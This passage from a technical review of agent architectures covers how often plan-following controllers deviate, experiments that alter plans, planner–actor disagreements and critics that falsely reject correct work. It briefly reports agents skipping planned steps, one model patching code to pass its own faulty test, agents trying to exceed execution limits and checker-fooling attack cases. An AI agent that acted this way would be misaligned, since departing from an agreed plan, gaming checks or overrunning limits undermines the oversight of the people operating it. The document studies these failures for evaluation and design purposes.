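Jia and colleagues use an LLM judge to read the trace and score the agent's adherence to its plan from 0 to 3. If the agent replans, the judge scores it against the new steps.

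| | Liu and colleagues | Oota and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of comparison | phase of work | plan step | plan step, as the judge reads it |
| Extra actions | lower the score if they fit no planned phase | ignored | left to the judge |
| Plan to compare with | fixed plan in the prompt | plan declared at the start | latest version of the plan |
| Result | 0 to 1 | pass or fail | 0 to 3 |

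These scores are more reliable for phases of coding work than for individual plan steps, which are much harder to recognise. Two of the researchers behind the formula labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the program's. For plan steps, Oota and colleagues had two people judge 100 runs of the household game and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.31 between the program and one person, 0.34 between the program and the other, and only 0.35 between the two people. People disagree about whether a run followed a loosely worded plan, so any single percentage for "runs that kept to the plan" is uncertain.

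The LLM judge tends to over-report errors. It caught 89% of the 65 annotated adherence errors in a test set, but annotators had marked only 52% of the errors it flagged. Jia and colleagues found that some of the others were real errors the annotators had missed, so the true share of false alarms is below 48%. They recommend the judge for debugging, where a person reviews each flag.

### How often controllers leave their plans

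Oota and colleagues had three models write a plan and then carry it out in an ordinary agent loop, choosing one action at a time. The plan was in the model's context, but no code enforced it. The table shows the percentage of runs that kept every step in order.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household game) | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
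| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The WebArena row is less certain than the others because the paper's text gives a range of 65.6% to 69.1% for that benchmark. In most runs on the other three benchmarks, the controller omitted at least one planned step or changed the order.

The models followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven. Some decline is expected because a longer plan has more steps to miss. A controller with an independent 80% chance of carrying out each step in its place would follow 41% of four-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans. For two of the three models, though, the decline on ALFWorld was clearly steeper than this calculation predicts. The longer plans were probably also for harder tasks.

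Agents that investigate IT failures abandon their plans about as readily. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave single agents the logs and alerts from simulated outages and asked them to find the cause. Both o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned their stated investigation plans in more than half of cases. The researchers don't define what counts as abandoning a plan, so the figure is rough. The agents also made their own plans instead of getting them from a separate planner.

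The reasons agents left the plan are more informative than how often they did. Some lost track of early steps as their context filled up. Others concluded too soon that they had found the cause and skipped the remaining checks. In a third group, new evidence had made the remaining steps pointless, and the agents carried on without writing new ones. They may have been right to drop the old steps, so their mistake was failing to replan, even though it looks like a failure to follow the plan.

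The best evidence of how much damage deviations do comes from Jia and colleagues, who used expert annotations of a research agent in which a manager makes plans and delegates work to a search agent. Their test set has 59 traces with 281 errors, and annotators could assign one error to several categories. The annotators linked 65 errors to plan adherence, fewer than to faulty tool calls (128) or inconsistent reasoning (140), but they rated 52 of the 65 as high-impact. Only 14 errors concerned the quality of the plan, and 3 of those were high-impact. In this system at least, deviating from the plan was a more serious problem than poor planning.

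The same data suggest that a reviewer should look specifically for deviations. Six judges, each looking for one kind of error, found 267 of the 281 errors and cited the right place in the trace for 241. A single general-purpose judge found at most 154 and cited the right place for 138.

### Changing the plan to see what happens

Liu and colleagues varied the plan and recorded how the controller responded. In 21,120 runs, four models tried to repair real bugs reported on GitHub using SWE-agent, an open-source harness for coding agents. Most of the analysis uses 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. There is no separate planner. One model does all the work, with the same four-phase plan in its system prompt for every bug. The experiment therefore shows how a controller treats a general plan it receives from outside, but not how it would treat a plan written for the bug at hand.

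The researchers tried eight settings. Three were the standard plan, no plan, and the standard plan repeated every five steps. Each of the other five changed the standard plan in one way, by removing reproduction, removing validation, adding runs of the project's existing tests at the start and end, adding a closing summary, or moving patching ahead of reproduction.

The four models behaved quite differently under the standard plan. In the table, a small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference in compliance between successful and failed runs.

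| Model | Habit under the standard plan | Compliance in successful runs | Effect of removing the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | follows all phases in order, but adds work outside them | higher (p = 0.00001) | fixes slightly fewer bugs |
| DeepSeek-R1 | complies least | higher (p = 0.032) | largest loss |
| DeepSeek-V3 | adds almost nothing, but skips and reorders phases | higher, possibly by chance (p = 0.60) | clear loss |
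| GPT-5 mini | often skips reproduction, mainly on easy bugs | lower, possibly by chance (p = 0.285) | fixes slightly fewer bugs |

GPT-5 mini is the exception, probably because of task difficulty. When a bug report already pointed to the faulty code, the model usually went straight to the patch and often succeeded. On harder bugs, it followed the plan more closely but failed more often. Comparing its successful and failed runs therefore makes compliance look slightly harmful, even though the difficulty of the bug explains both the compliance and the failures.

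The positive links for the other models need similar caution. A run that breaks down early will miss the later phases and fail, so the breakdown can cause both the low compliance and the failure. The settings in which the researchers changed the plan are better evidence, because the plan did not depend on how the run was going.

Every model fixed fewer bugs when the plan was removed. The drop was largest for the two DeepSeek models, which had followed the plan least. Without it, they mostly went straight from navigation to writing a patch. A plan can evidently help even a controller that follows it only loosely, perhaps by prompting it to do more than write a patch.

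Yet each model also fixed some bugs only without the plan: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Many of these fixes were luck. When Liu and colleagues counted only bugs with the same outcome in three repeated runs of the standard plan, the numbers fell to 4, 16, 4 and 7. In the cases they inspected, the plan required a reproduction test, and the model wrote a faulty one, then repeatedly patched the code to satisfy it. Without that instruction, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. They warn that the models may have remembered some of these fixes from their training data.

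Incomplete plans did more harm than no plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini tend to reproduce bugs without being told to. Given a plan without the reproduction phase, they did so less consistently than with no plan and fixed notably fewer bugs. Removing validation from the plan hurt GPT-5 mini badly, because it relies on that phase to catch and repair its own wrong patches. Controllers seem to treat a step missing from the plan as one they should not do. The DeepSeek-R1 results add little here because, in the setting without reproduction, it wrote malformed tool calls on 349 tasks, which reflects its use of the harness more than its use of plans.

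Adding phases to the plan helped little. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran the projects' existing tests unprompted, so instructing them to do so changed almost nothing. DeepSeek-V3 did not, and its success fell when the plan had it run them first, probably because long test reports at the start of the run led it to work on problems with the test environment. When the plan put the patch before reproduction, Devstral-small still reproduced bugs first. DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan and fixed 196 bugs, up from 191, but the gain disappeared on the tasks with stable outcomes (38.0% against 38.3%).

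The simplest change, repeating the standard plan every five steps, worked best and increased success for all four models. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a plan at the top of the context loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up below it. The results only partly fit this explanation, because compliance rose for DeepSeek-V3 but stayed about the same for the other three models. The reminder may have helped those three focus on the bug without making them follow the phases more closely.

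Compliance also depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that the models are less likely to have seen in training, compliance was 13% lower on average. The two DeepSeek models often spent the whole run navigating and patching and never reached validation. This comparison is based on only 31 tasks, chosen because at least one of the models could solve them with the standard plan.

### When the two roles disagree about the facts

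A controller can pursue the right step and still take the wrong action because it has misread the situation. Li and colleagues give an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The planner locates a box correctly and sets a sub-goal. The actor accepts the sub-goal but misjudges the box's position as one column too far to the right. It then pushes right twice when it should have gone right and then up, which makes the puzzle unsolvable. A stricter instruction to follow the plan would not have helped because the actor was already pursuing the sub-goal, even though the trace looks as if it disobeyed.

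GPT-5.6-sol reviewed failed runs of Sokoban and MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with doors and keys. In 85.0% of the runs, the planner and actor had contradicted each other about the state of the game at least once. In 31.1%, the actor had failed to pursue its assigned sub-goal. Plain inability to plan or act accounted for 8.4%. The categories overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

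Of the runs in which the actor pursued every sub-goal, 82.9% also contained at least one contradiction, so the 85.0% does not measure the share of failures that disagreement caused. The two roles are likely to disagree about something over a long game, and many of those disagreements may not matter.

Controlled interventions give better evidence. Li and colleagues froze single moments of play, kept the actor, screen and sub-goal the same, and changed only the extra information the actor received. The actor got no extra information, a state description with random values, irrelevant or unimportant text, or the relevant facts as Claude Opus 5 reported them.

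| | No addition | Random values | Irrelevant or unimportant text | Relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked sub-goal: GPT-5.6-sol hands control back to the planner | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 94.5% |
| Feasible sub-goal: Qwen3-VL-8B's first action makes progress | 32.2% | 29.2% | 35.8% | 80.9% |

In the first row, GPT-5.6-sol almost never returned an impossible sub-goal to the planner, though it had a way to do so. When given the relevant facts, it nearly always did, so it evidently could request a new plan but had not detected that it needed one.

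These interventions gave the actor accurate information, so they don't show whether agreement between the roles helps by itself. ConPAct tests this more directly because it uses no outside source of truth. Its code compares the two roles' descriptions of the same screen, pauses all actions when they conflict, and sends the disputed points to both. With GPT-5.6-sol as planner and the related model GPT-5.6-terra as actor, this increased the success rate on MiniGrid from 38.6% to 54.4%.

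In a Sokoban test with the same pair of models, discussion resolved 98.0% of disagreements when both roles could revise their positions, but only 37.7% when the actor alone could. The two roles can still agree on a mistake. The benefit was much smaller on ordinary desktop tasks, where the success rate rose by about one percentage point over the better of two simpler designs. Grid puzzles are an extreme case because a single misjudged square can ruin the whole run.

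### Should a controller always obey?

The argument that the controller should carry out only the steps it receives has some force. It assumes that the planner represents the user's goal more accurately than the controller does, that departures from the plan make success less likely, and that nobody can supervise an agent whose actions don't match its stated plan.

The planner has better information than the controller about the user's request, but often not about the facts. A controller that never sees the request, like VeriMAP's, can't improve on the plan's purpose. But the planner usually writes the plan before any tool call has returned a result, so the controller is the first to receive the information that the white lamp is sold out. Even the strongest planners that Sun and colleagues tested often broke a task's constraints, and a controller that always followed the plan would carry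 out those mistakes. An incomplete plan can also suppress useful steps that the controller would otherwise have taken, as the coding experiment showed.

The evidence is mixed on whether departures from the plan reduce success. Oota and colleagues built controllers whose code forces them to follow the plan. In their main result, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 48% to 92%. However, that controller tries up to four different plans, each from a fresh start, and keeps the run that a judge rates highest. A shop handling a customer's order can't start over in this way. Two of their other designs offer a fairer test. One carries out a fixed plan, and the other carries out one step at a time and revises the rest of the plan when necessary. The table gives success rates in percent.

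| Benchmark | Model | Plan as advice only | Fixed plan, enforced | Enforced plan with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 |
| | Gemma-4 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 |
| | Gemma-4 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 |
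| | Qwen3.6 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 |
| | Gemma-4 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 |

Enforcing a fixed plan beat giving it as advice in seven of the nine rows, though several of the differences are small. Enforcement therefore tends to help, and it helped Gemma-4, the weakest of the three models on ALFWorld and SWE-bench, by far the most. Revising the plan along the way beat the fixed plan in six of the nine rows. This counts against the strict view, because a controller that may never question the plan's steps gives the planner no reason to revise them. The designs also differ in their prompts and in how they divide the work, so the table can't isolate the effect of enforcement.

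Jha and colleagues report a stronger result in favour of taking control away from the model. They wrote a procedure for tracing an outage through a network of services and measured recall of the true causes, counting only consistent success across three attempts. Recall was 2.9% when GPT-5.1 received the procedure as instructions and had to follow it unaided, and 88.6% when ordinary code ran the procedure and called on the model only to interpret the evidence about one service at a time. Part of the gain must come from giving the model less evidence at a time. The steps are not fixed in advance, because whenever the model changes its conclusion about one service, the code sends it back to reconsider the neighbouring ones.

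The concern about supervision is the strongest part of the argument, but it applies mainly to actions that change state. A customer who said "yes" to an exchange agreed only to that exchange, however sensible the controller's improvement might be. An extra check of the order status doesn't raise the same concern. Nor does the concern justify carrying out a step that has become impossible or harmful, because a controller that stops and reports the problem is easy to supervise. Liu and colleagues reach a similar view from their coding runs, recommending the use of compliance as a warning signal during a run and advising against maximising it for its own sake.

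A narrower rule fits the evidence better than strict obedience. The controller may add reads that the user's permissions cover, but it may not make writes that the current plan doesn't list. If a step no longer makes sense, it must hand the plan back before acting. The hand-back is the least dependable part, given that GPT-5.6-sol handed back only 0.4% of impossible sub-goals without help. An instruction to "report problems" is unlikely to be enough. The harness would have to put the relevant facts beside each step, such as the current stock of white lamps, so that the controller can recognise a problem. The harness can enforce the rule about writes without relying on the model, by refusing any write that isn't in the plan.

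## When the critic rejects correct work

Suppose the planner and the controller both work correctly. The customer says "yes", the exchange goes through, and the order in the database now lists the white lamp. But the critic receives only the last few messages of the conversation. It finds no proof of an exchange there and rejects the run, so the customer never hears that the lamp is on its way.

### What counts as a false rejection

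A rejection is false if the output satisfies the user's request, even if the critic's evidence made rejection seem sensible. A careful person with the same few messages might also have refused to approve the lamp run, but the exchange is in place, so the rejection is false. Giving the critic the order record would fix this, whereas a more lenient prompt would only make it guess.

If the controller made the exchange without asking, a critic that enforces the shop's policy is right to reject the run, even though the final database is correct. A single verdict can't show that the agent reached the right result in the wrong way. The critic for website-operating agents described in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives two: a score for how well the agent worked, and a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the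 task done. When a benchmark checks only the final result, some of the rejections it counts as false may be justified.

A critic can also decline to judge. In the lamp run, it could correctly answer "I can't confirm the exchange from these messages", and the system should then fetch the order record. If the system allows only "accept" and "reject", it has to store this answer as one of the two, and the trace no longer shows whether the critic found a fault or lacked evidence.

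False acceptance and false rejection need separate rates, because a critic that rejects everything never accepts bad work. The term "false positive" can mislead, because it means a false acceptance in most research on critics but a false rejection where the critic's job is to flag errors.

### Why critics reject correct work

Some critics impose requirements the task does not. When a language model writes a rubric, a list of points to check, it often includes criteria the user never stated, which Rosset and colleagues call "phantom criteria". A rubric for the lamp run might demand a tracking number, for example. Checking programs can contain similar mistakes. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop task about an order with three office items. The checking program identified office items by keywords that included "keyboard" and "chair" but not "headphones", so it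 counted two items instead of three and rejected all nine correct solutions.

Critics can learn unnecessary requirements from people. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) examined 9,370 suggestions that customer-support staff had rejected over four days and estimated that 37.2% of the rejections came from personal preferences or optional steps. A critic trained on those decisions would learn to reject acceptable work.

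Other critics accept only one way to do the task. In a banking task from VerifierBench, the checking program's list of permitted tools left out a harmless read-only query. The program treated the query as an unauthorised change and again rejected all nine correct solutions. Another program rejected every repair to the web framework Django that changed a file named `__init__.py`, though the task didn't forbid changing that file. In the shop, a critic that expects customers to authenticate by email might reject a run that authenticated a customer by name and zip code.

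In the lamp run, the critic rejected correct work because it was missing evidence. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested a critic on retail tasks under much the same conditions in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*. It saw at most eight recent messages and had no access to the database. For agents that use websites, the evidence is in screenshots. The critic can miss the one that matters if it receives only the last few, but has to search through many if it receives them all. Rosset and colleagues score every screenshot against every criterion and give the critic the most relevant ones for each.

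A checking program can also lack evidence. Yin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write programs to check an exchange of earbuds in the simulated store. In one harness, the model never completed the exchange itself while writing the program, so the program had no usable record of the correct final state of the database and rejected all nine correct solutions. In another harness, the same model first made the exchange in a practice environment and stored the result, and its program accepted all nine. Both programs rejected all eight incorrect solutions, so they would have scored the same on a test with only incorrect solutions.

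Format checks can reject correct answers because of how they are written. For example, a program that compares text will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, although they are the same number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers used to train language models, describes an audit of 226,000 rejected answers. The audit found that 38.5% were correct, and that the most common reason for wrongly rejecting them was a difference in language, formatting or notation. In another audit, four configurations of widely used maths checkers were given answers mathematically identical to the reference, and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the configuration.

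Finally, a critic can crash, time out or write something that the harness can't read, and the harness may record this as a rejection. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) recorded such failures as acceptances instead. Several models reviewed the same 100 answers to olympiad maths problems, of which 52 were correct. One reviewer rejected only 1 of the 52, but 16 of its reviews were unreadable. If all 16 had been of correct answers and had been recorded as rejections, the false rejections would have risen to 17 of 52, or 33%. That is the worst case, but it shows that the rule for handling errors can affect the false rejection rate more than the critic's judgement does.

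### GPT-4 as its own critic

False rejection was already a serious problem in 2024. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 check proposed solutions that a program could also verify. The puzzles were Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), graph colouring (giving connected points different colours), Blocksworld (planning how to stack blocks) and Mystery Blocksworld (the same problem with the words disguised).

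The last column of the table, calculated from the study's counts, gives the accuracy a critic would get by rejecting every solution without reading it.

| Puzzle | Correct solutions rejected | Incorrect solutions accepted | GPT-4's accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% | 87.0% | 74.9% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% | 72.4% | 76.4% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% | 71.8% | 69.0% |
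| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected 100 of the 103 correct plans. Its accuracy was still 79.6%, because it rejected nearly every plan and most of the plans were wrong.

Calculation errors don't explain all of the false rejections. When GPT-4 had to evaluate correct Game of 24 expressions before judging them, it got 24 for 81.6% of them but called only 79.1% correct, so it sometimes rejected an expression after working out the right answer. In graph colouring, GPT-4's success rate was 16% with a single unchecked attempt, but only 2% when it checked its own proposals over up to 15 rounds. These error rates are out of date, but a critic tested mostly on bad work can still score high accuracy while rejecting much of the correct work.

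### Programs that reject everything

VerifierBench tests how well current agents write checking programs. For each task, an agent receives the instruction and environment and writes a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any proposed solution, rather than solving the task itself. Yin and colleagues then run the program on solutions the agent was never given.

The 4,993 test cases cover 222 tasks from six agent benchmarks, including τ²-bench. Of these, 1,566 are valid solutions: one reference solution per task, 840 versions with cosmetic changes, and 504 that use another implementation or route. The other 3,427 are invalid and consist of 2,629 ordinary errors, such as partial solutions and near misses, and 798 attacks designed to fool a checker.

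Each of the 19 models wrote programs that rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones. The programs accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones, depending on the model. The main score is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, so a program that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect program scores 100. The table shows the four highest-scoring models and the two lowest.

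| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% | 14.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

All these models ran in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.8 did better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, where it scored 66.2, the highest of the study's 36 combinations of model and harness.

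Programs explicitly rejected 57.1% to 100% of the valid solutions they didn't accept, depending on the model. Any others got no verdict because the program was missing, crashed or timed out.

Acceptance rates varied widely by type of task. Averaged over the models, programs accepted 79.2% of valid solutions when they checked the wording of tool calls, 40.2% when they checked changes to code, and 27.7% when they checked an agent's interactions or the resulting state of an environment. The simulated store belongs to the last group.

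Most of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, valid or not. For the nine models with detailed records, these programs produced 87.9% to 96.0% of all false rejections. In separate runs, Yin and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write programs for all the tasks under four settings. Under each setting, 68 to 75 of the 222 programs rejected everything. The published counts imply that the remaining programs falsely rejected only about 2% to 4% of valid solutions. False rejection in this benchmark therefore comes mostly from broken programs, and much less from strict programs that misjudge close cases. The broken programs also reject every invalid solution, which makes the rejection rates in the table look better than they should.

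The agents could have caught this by testing their programs on their own solutions, and many did run such tests. To find out why the tests didn't help, Yin and colleagues read the code and traces of 16 programs, from 12 tasks, whose false rejections they could attribute to a check that the task didn't justify.

For eight of the programs, every correct solution the agent tested was one that the unjustified check allowed. The agent that banned changes to `__init__.py` tested its program with a correct repair to a different file, `query.py`. The program accepted that repair and rejected a wrong one, so it appeared to work. Testing more repairs to `query.py` would not have exposed the ban, and testing more wrong solutions would not have either, since a bad check rejects those too.

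In the other eight cases, no correct solution passed the agent's tests. In the banking example, the agent had used all 20 of its allowed executions in the environment, so it couldn't finish the test. It submitted the program anyway and said in its final message that the testing was incomplete, as the other seven agents did. Yin and colleagues chose these 16 cases to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is.

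Extra reasoning didn't solve the problem. Switching GPT-6 Astra from low to high effort raised its score by 0.5 points in one harness and lowered it by 1.3 in the other. High effort also left less room for testing. In the first harness, the agent tried to exceed its execution allowance on 77 of the 127 tasks that allowed executions, up from 4 at low effort.

These results concern programs written in advance, whose checks can't adapt to an unusual solution. A live LLM critic that reads the order, by contrast, may well recognise headphones as office equipment. VerifierBench is most relevant to designs such as VeriMAP, whose planner writes some of the critic's checks as Python code before the controller acts.

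### Critics that accept too readily

Model-based critics often make the opposite mistake and accept incorrect work. Some LLM judges will approve a response that is just a single colon. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, an LLM checking answers to a standard set of maths problems accepted 33.6% of the incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no incorrect answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones.

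There are exceptions, and the survey concludes that the direction of a checker's error depends on what it tests and who built it. One model trained to score maths answers rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of incorrect ones. Tests written by language models for software repairs were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference repair, much like the broken programs in VerifierBench.

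Many of the checkers in the survey have a reference answer, which a critic in production lacks. The studies by Rosset and colleagues and by Tanveer come closer to production conditions because their critics have no reference answer either. The first three rows below come from 140 human-labelled runs of a web agent, and the others from Tanveer's 100 maths answers.

| Critic | Correct work rejected | Incorrect work accepted |
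|---|---|---|
| Judge from the WebVoyager benchmark, using GPT-4o | 24% | 45% |
| The same judge, using GPT-5.2 | 44% | 10% |
| Rosset and colleagues' critic, using GPT-5.2 | 32% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reviewing its own answers | 35% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-20b reviewing the same answers | 2% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reviewing the same answers | 0% | 96% |

With a stronger model, the WebVoyager judge accepted much less bad work but rejected much more good work. Rosset and colleagues designed a critic that almost never accepted a failed run but still rejected about a third of the successful ones. They aimed mainly to reduce false acceptance, which suits a system that trains on the accepted runs. The same error rates would suit a shop that screens its replies less well, because it would hold back about a third of the good ones.

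In Tanveer's test, a model reviewing its own work rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers, which complicates the concern that a critic will agree too readily with its own model. Del Rosario and colleagues' advice to use a different model still looks sound for avoiding false rejections, although gpt-oss-20b also accepted far more errors. Tanveer also had to shorten the answers to their last 2,000 characters, so the reviewers didn't see the early steps of the longer ones.

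Critics reject correct work most often on hard tasks. In another study from the survey, a critic without a reference answer rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. An average false rejection rate can therefore seem acceptable even when the critic rejects about half of the correct answers to the hardest problems.

Some rejections look false only because the human label is wrong. In a second set of web runs, Rosset and colleagues asked people to judge each run, then showed them the critic's verdict and reasons. The people changed 16.6% of their judgements, nearly always from success to failure, because the critic had identified something they had missed. With the revised labels, the measured false rejection rate fell from 62% to 35%. Some people may have deferred to the critic, but long runs are evidently hard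 for people to judge too.

### How many rejections are mistaken

An operator who sees a rejection wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. The false rejection rate alone can't answer this, because it describes what happens to correct outputs and the operator doesn't know whether the output is correct. The answer also depends on how often the agent succeeds:

share of rejections that are mistaken = (*c* × *f*) ÷ (*c* × *f* + (1 − *c*) × *r*)

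Here *c* is the share of outputs that are correct, *f* is the share of correct outputs that the critic rejects, and *r* is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. The retail critic in Zhang and colleagues' study rejected 16 of 92 correct outputs (17%) and 83 of 137 incorrect ones (61%). The table applies those rates to 1,000 outputs from agents of different quality.

| Outputs that are correct | Correct outputs rejected | Incorrect outputs rejected | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
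|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70 | 364 | 16% |
| 60% | 104 | 242 | 30% |
| 78% | 136 | 133 | 50% |
| 90% | 157 | 61 | 72% |

The critic is the same in every row. When the agent is right 40% of the time, roughly its accuracy in the study, about one in six rejected outputs is correct. If the agent's accuracy improves to 90%, nearly three in four rejected outputs are correct, because there are so few incorrect ones to reject. To bring that share back down to 16%, the critic would have to reject only about 1.3% of correct outputs while still catching 61% of incorrect ones.

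The calculation assumes that the two rates stay the same as the agent improves, which probably makes the critic look better than it is. In one study from the survey, the share of incorrect answers that a critic caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger, presumably because its remaining errors were harder to spot.

Papers don't always make clear which of the two quantities they report. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for monitoring agents, controls the "false alarm rate", the chance of flagging a successful run as a failure, which is *f* in the formula. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) gives a "false positive rate" of 12% for its critic but explains it as about one in eight of the critic's flags being non-issues. By that explanation, 12% is the share of flags that are mistaken, which doesn't measure how often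 the critic objects to correct work.

### Requiring several critics to agree

Some systems use several critics and release an output only if all of them accept it. This reduces false acceptance, but each critic adds another chance of false rejection. If three critics each reject 17% of correct outputs and their errors are independent, all three accept a correct output with probability 0.83³, or about 57%, so the system rejects the other 43%.

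With the same rates, a majority vote gives a quite different result:

| Rule | Correct outputs rejected | Incorrect outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 17% | 39% |
| All three must accept | 43% | 6% |
| Two of three must accept | 8% | 34% |

The majority vote improves on a single critic in both columns, but it blocks far less bad work than unanimity. Unanimity makes sense where a false acceptance would be very costly, such as when it would send a large refund to the wrong person.

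Real critics tend to make the same mistakes, so the assumption of independence is too strong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading LLM judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. When errors overlap like this, requiring unanimity would reject between 17% and 43% of correct outputs, and the gains from either rule would be smaller.

If every critic must approve a piece of work, one critic that stops working can block all approvals. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built a system to search for a proof of an open problem in coding theory, about how much of a two-way exchange an adversary can erase before the message is lost. Three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked every attempt submitted as complete, and all three had to approve it. If a model returned an error or an unreadable answer, the system recorded "not approved".

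Together, the two rules made approval impossible most of the time, though each is cautious and defensible on its own. Twelve attempts reached the critics over three runs that took 186 hours and cost $5,694. In ten of the twelve cases, the Claude critic produced no usable review, eight times because the system couldn't read its output and twice because of an error in the connection to the model. No proof could have passed in those cases, however good. The runs finished normally, and the records looked the same as if all three models had found a mathematical fault.

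No one knows whether the system rejected any correct proof, and it may well not have. In three cases, the Gemini critic approved an attempt that the GPT critic rejected. No expert has settled which critic was right, but the researchers say the disagreement prevented three unsupported announcements that the problem was solved. A majority vote would also have blocked those attempts, since only one critic approved each.

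The researchers suggest storing "no verdict" separately from "rejected" and alerting the operator whenever a critic fails to give a verdict. The system could then repeat the failed review before accepting or rejecting the proof. An unchecked proof would still not get through, and the operator would learn about a broken critic on the first attempt.

### Testing a critic

The first test is to give the critic a solution known to be correct. In VerifierBench, one correct solution per task would have exposed every program that rejected everything. For the lamp, the correct solution could be a finished exchange that includes the customer's "yes". The critic should receive exactly what it would in a live run. If the harness normally cuts the conversation to eight messages and withholds the database, a test that includes the full record won't reveal the problem.

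The next step is to vary the solution in ways that the task allows. Yin and colleagues recommend tracing each of the critic's conditions back to the instructions, the tool definitions or the rules of the environment, and then testing the choices that these leave open. In the shop, the agent might authenticate the customer by name and zip code, or reread the order after the exchange. Each permitted variation needs a counterpart that breaks a real rule, such as an exchange without consent, so that the critic can't pass just by being lenient. Yin and colleagues have not measured how much this would improve the programs that agents write.

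Altering the critic's checks, which software engineers call mutation testing, shows whether the test cases cover them. For example, removing the check for the customer's consent should change at least one verdict. If no verdict changes, none of the test cases depends on consent, and a mistake in that check would go unnoticed. For an LLM critic, deleting a criterion from the prompt removes the check.

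An LLM critic may give different verdicts when it checks the same solution repeatedly from the same starting state, whereas a program should always give the same one. The tester should therefore run the critic several times on each correct solution and record how often it rejects that solution. Rosset and colleagues can run several copies of their critic in parallel and take the majority verdict on whether the task succeeded.

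Yin and colleagues applied these ideas to the benchmarks themselves before using them. Their audit, Verifier4Verifier, has six checks:

1. The benchmark's own checking program must agree with the label on every test case.
2. It must give the same verdict when it runs again.
3. Each recorded verdict must be traceable to the exact test case and program version behind it.
4. Two cases that look identical to the program must not have opposite labels.
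5. The test cases must expose programs that accept everything, reject everything or accept only the reference solution.
6. Some verdict must change when the researchers alter one of the program's checks, which they did in 1,410 ways.

The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks. In 35 of those 45, the benchmark's software had counted skipped tests as passed, which can cause false acceptance. Teams should therefore check a benchmark before calibrating a critic against it.

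Establishing that a critic has a low false rejection rate takes many correct outputs. The single rejection among 52 correct answers in Tanveer's study is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. A tester would need about 230 correct outputs with no rejections to show with 95% confidence that a critic rejects fewer than 1.3% of correct outputs, the level calculated above for an agent that is right 90% of the time. These outputs should come from the agent the critic will judge, and the test needs repeating when that agent changes. For training, Gupta and Joshi similarly recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and at the end, along with the share of reviews that contain no valid verdict.

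## What is gained and lost by acting on a rejection

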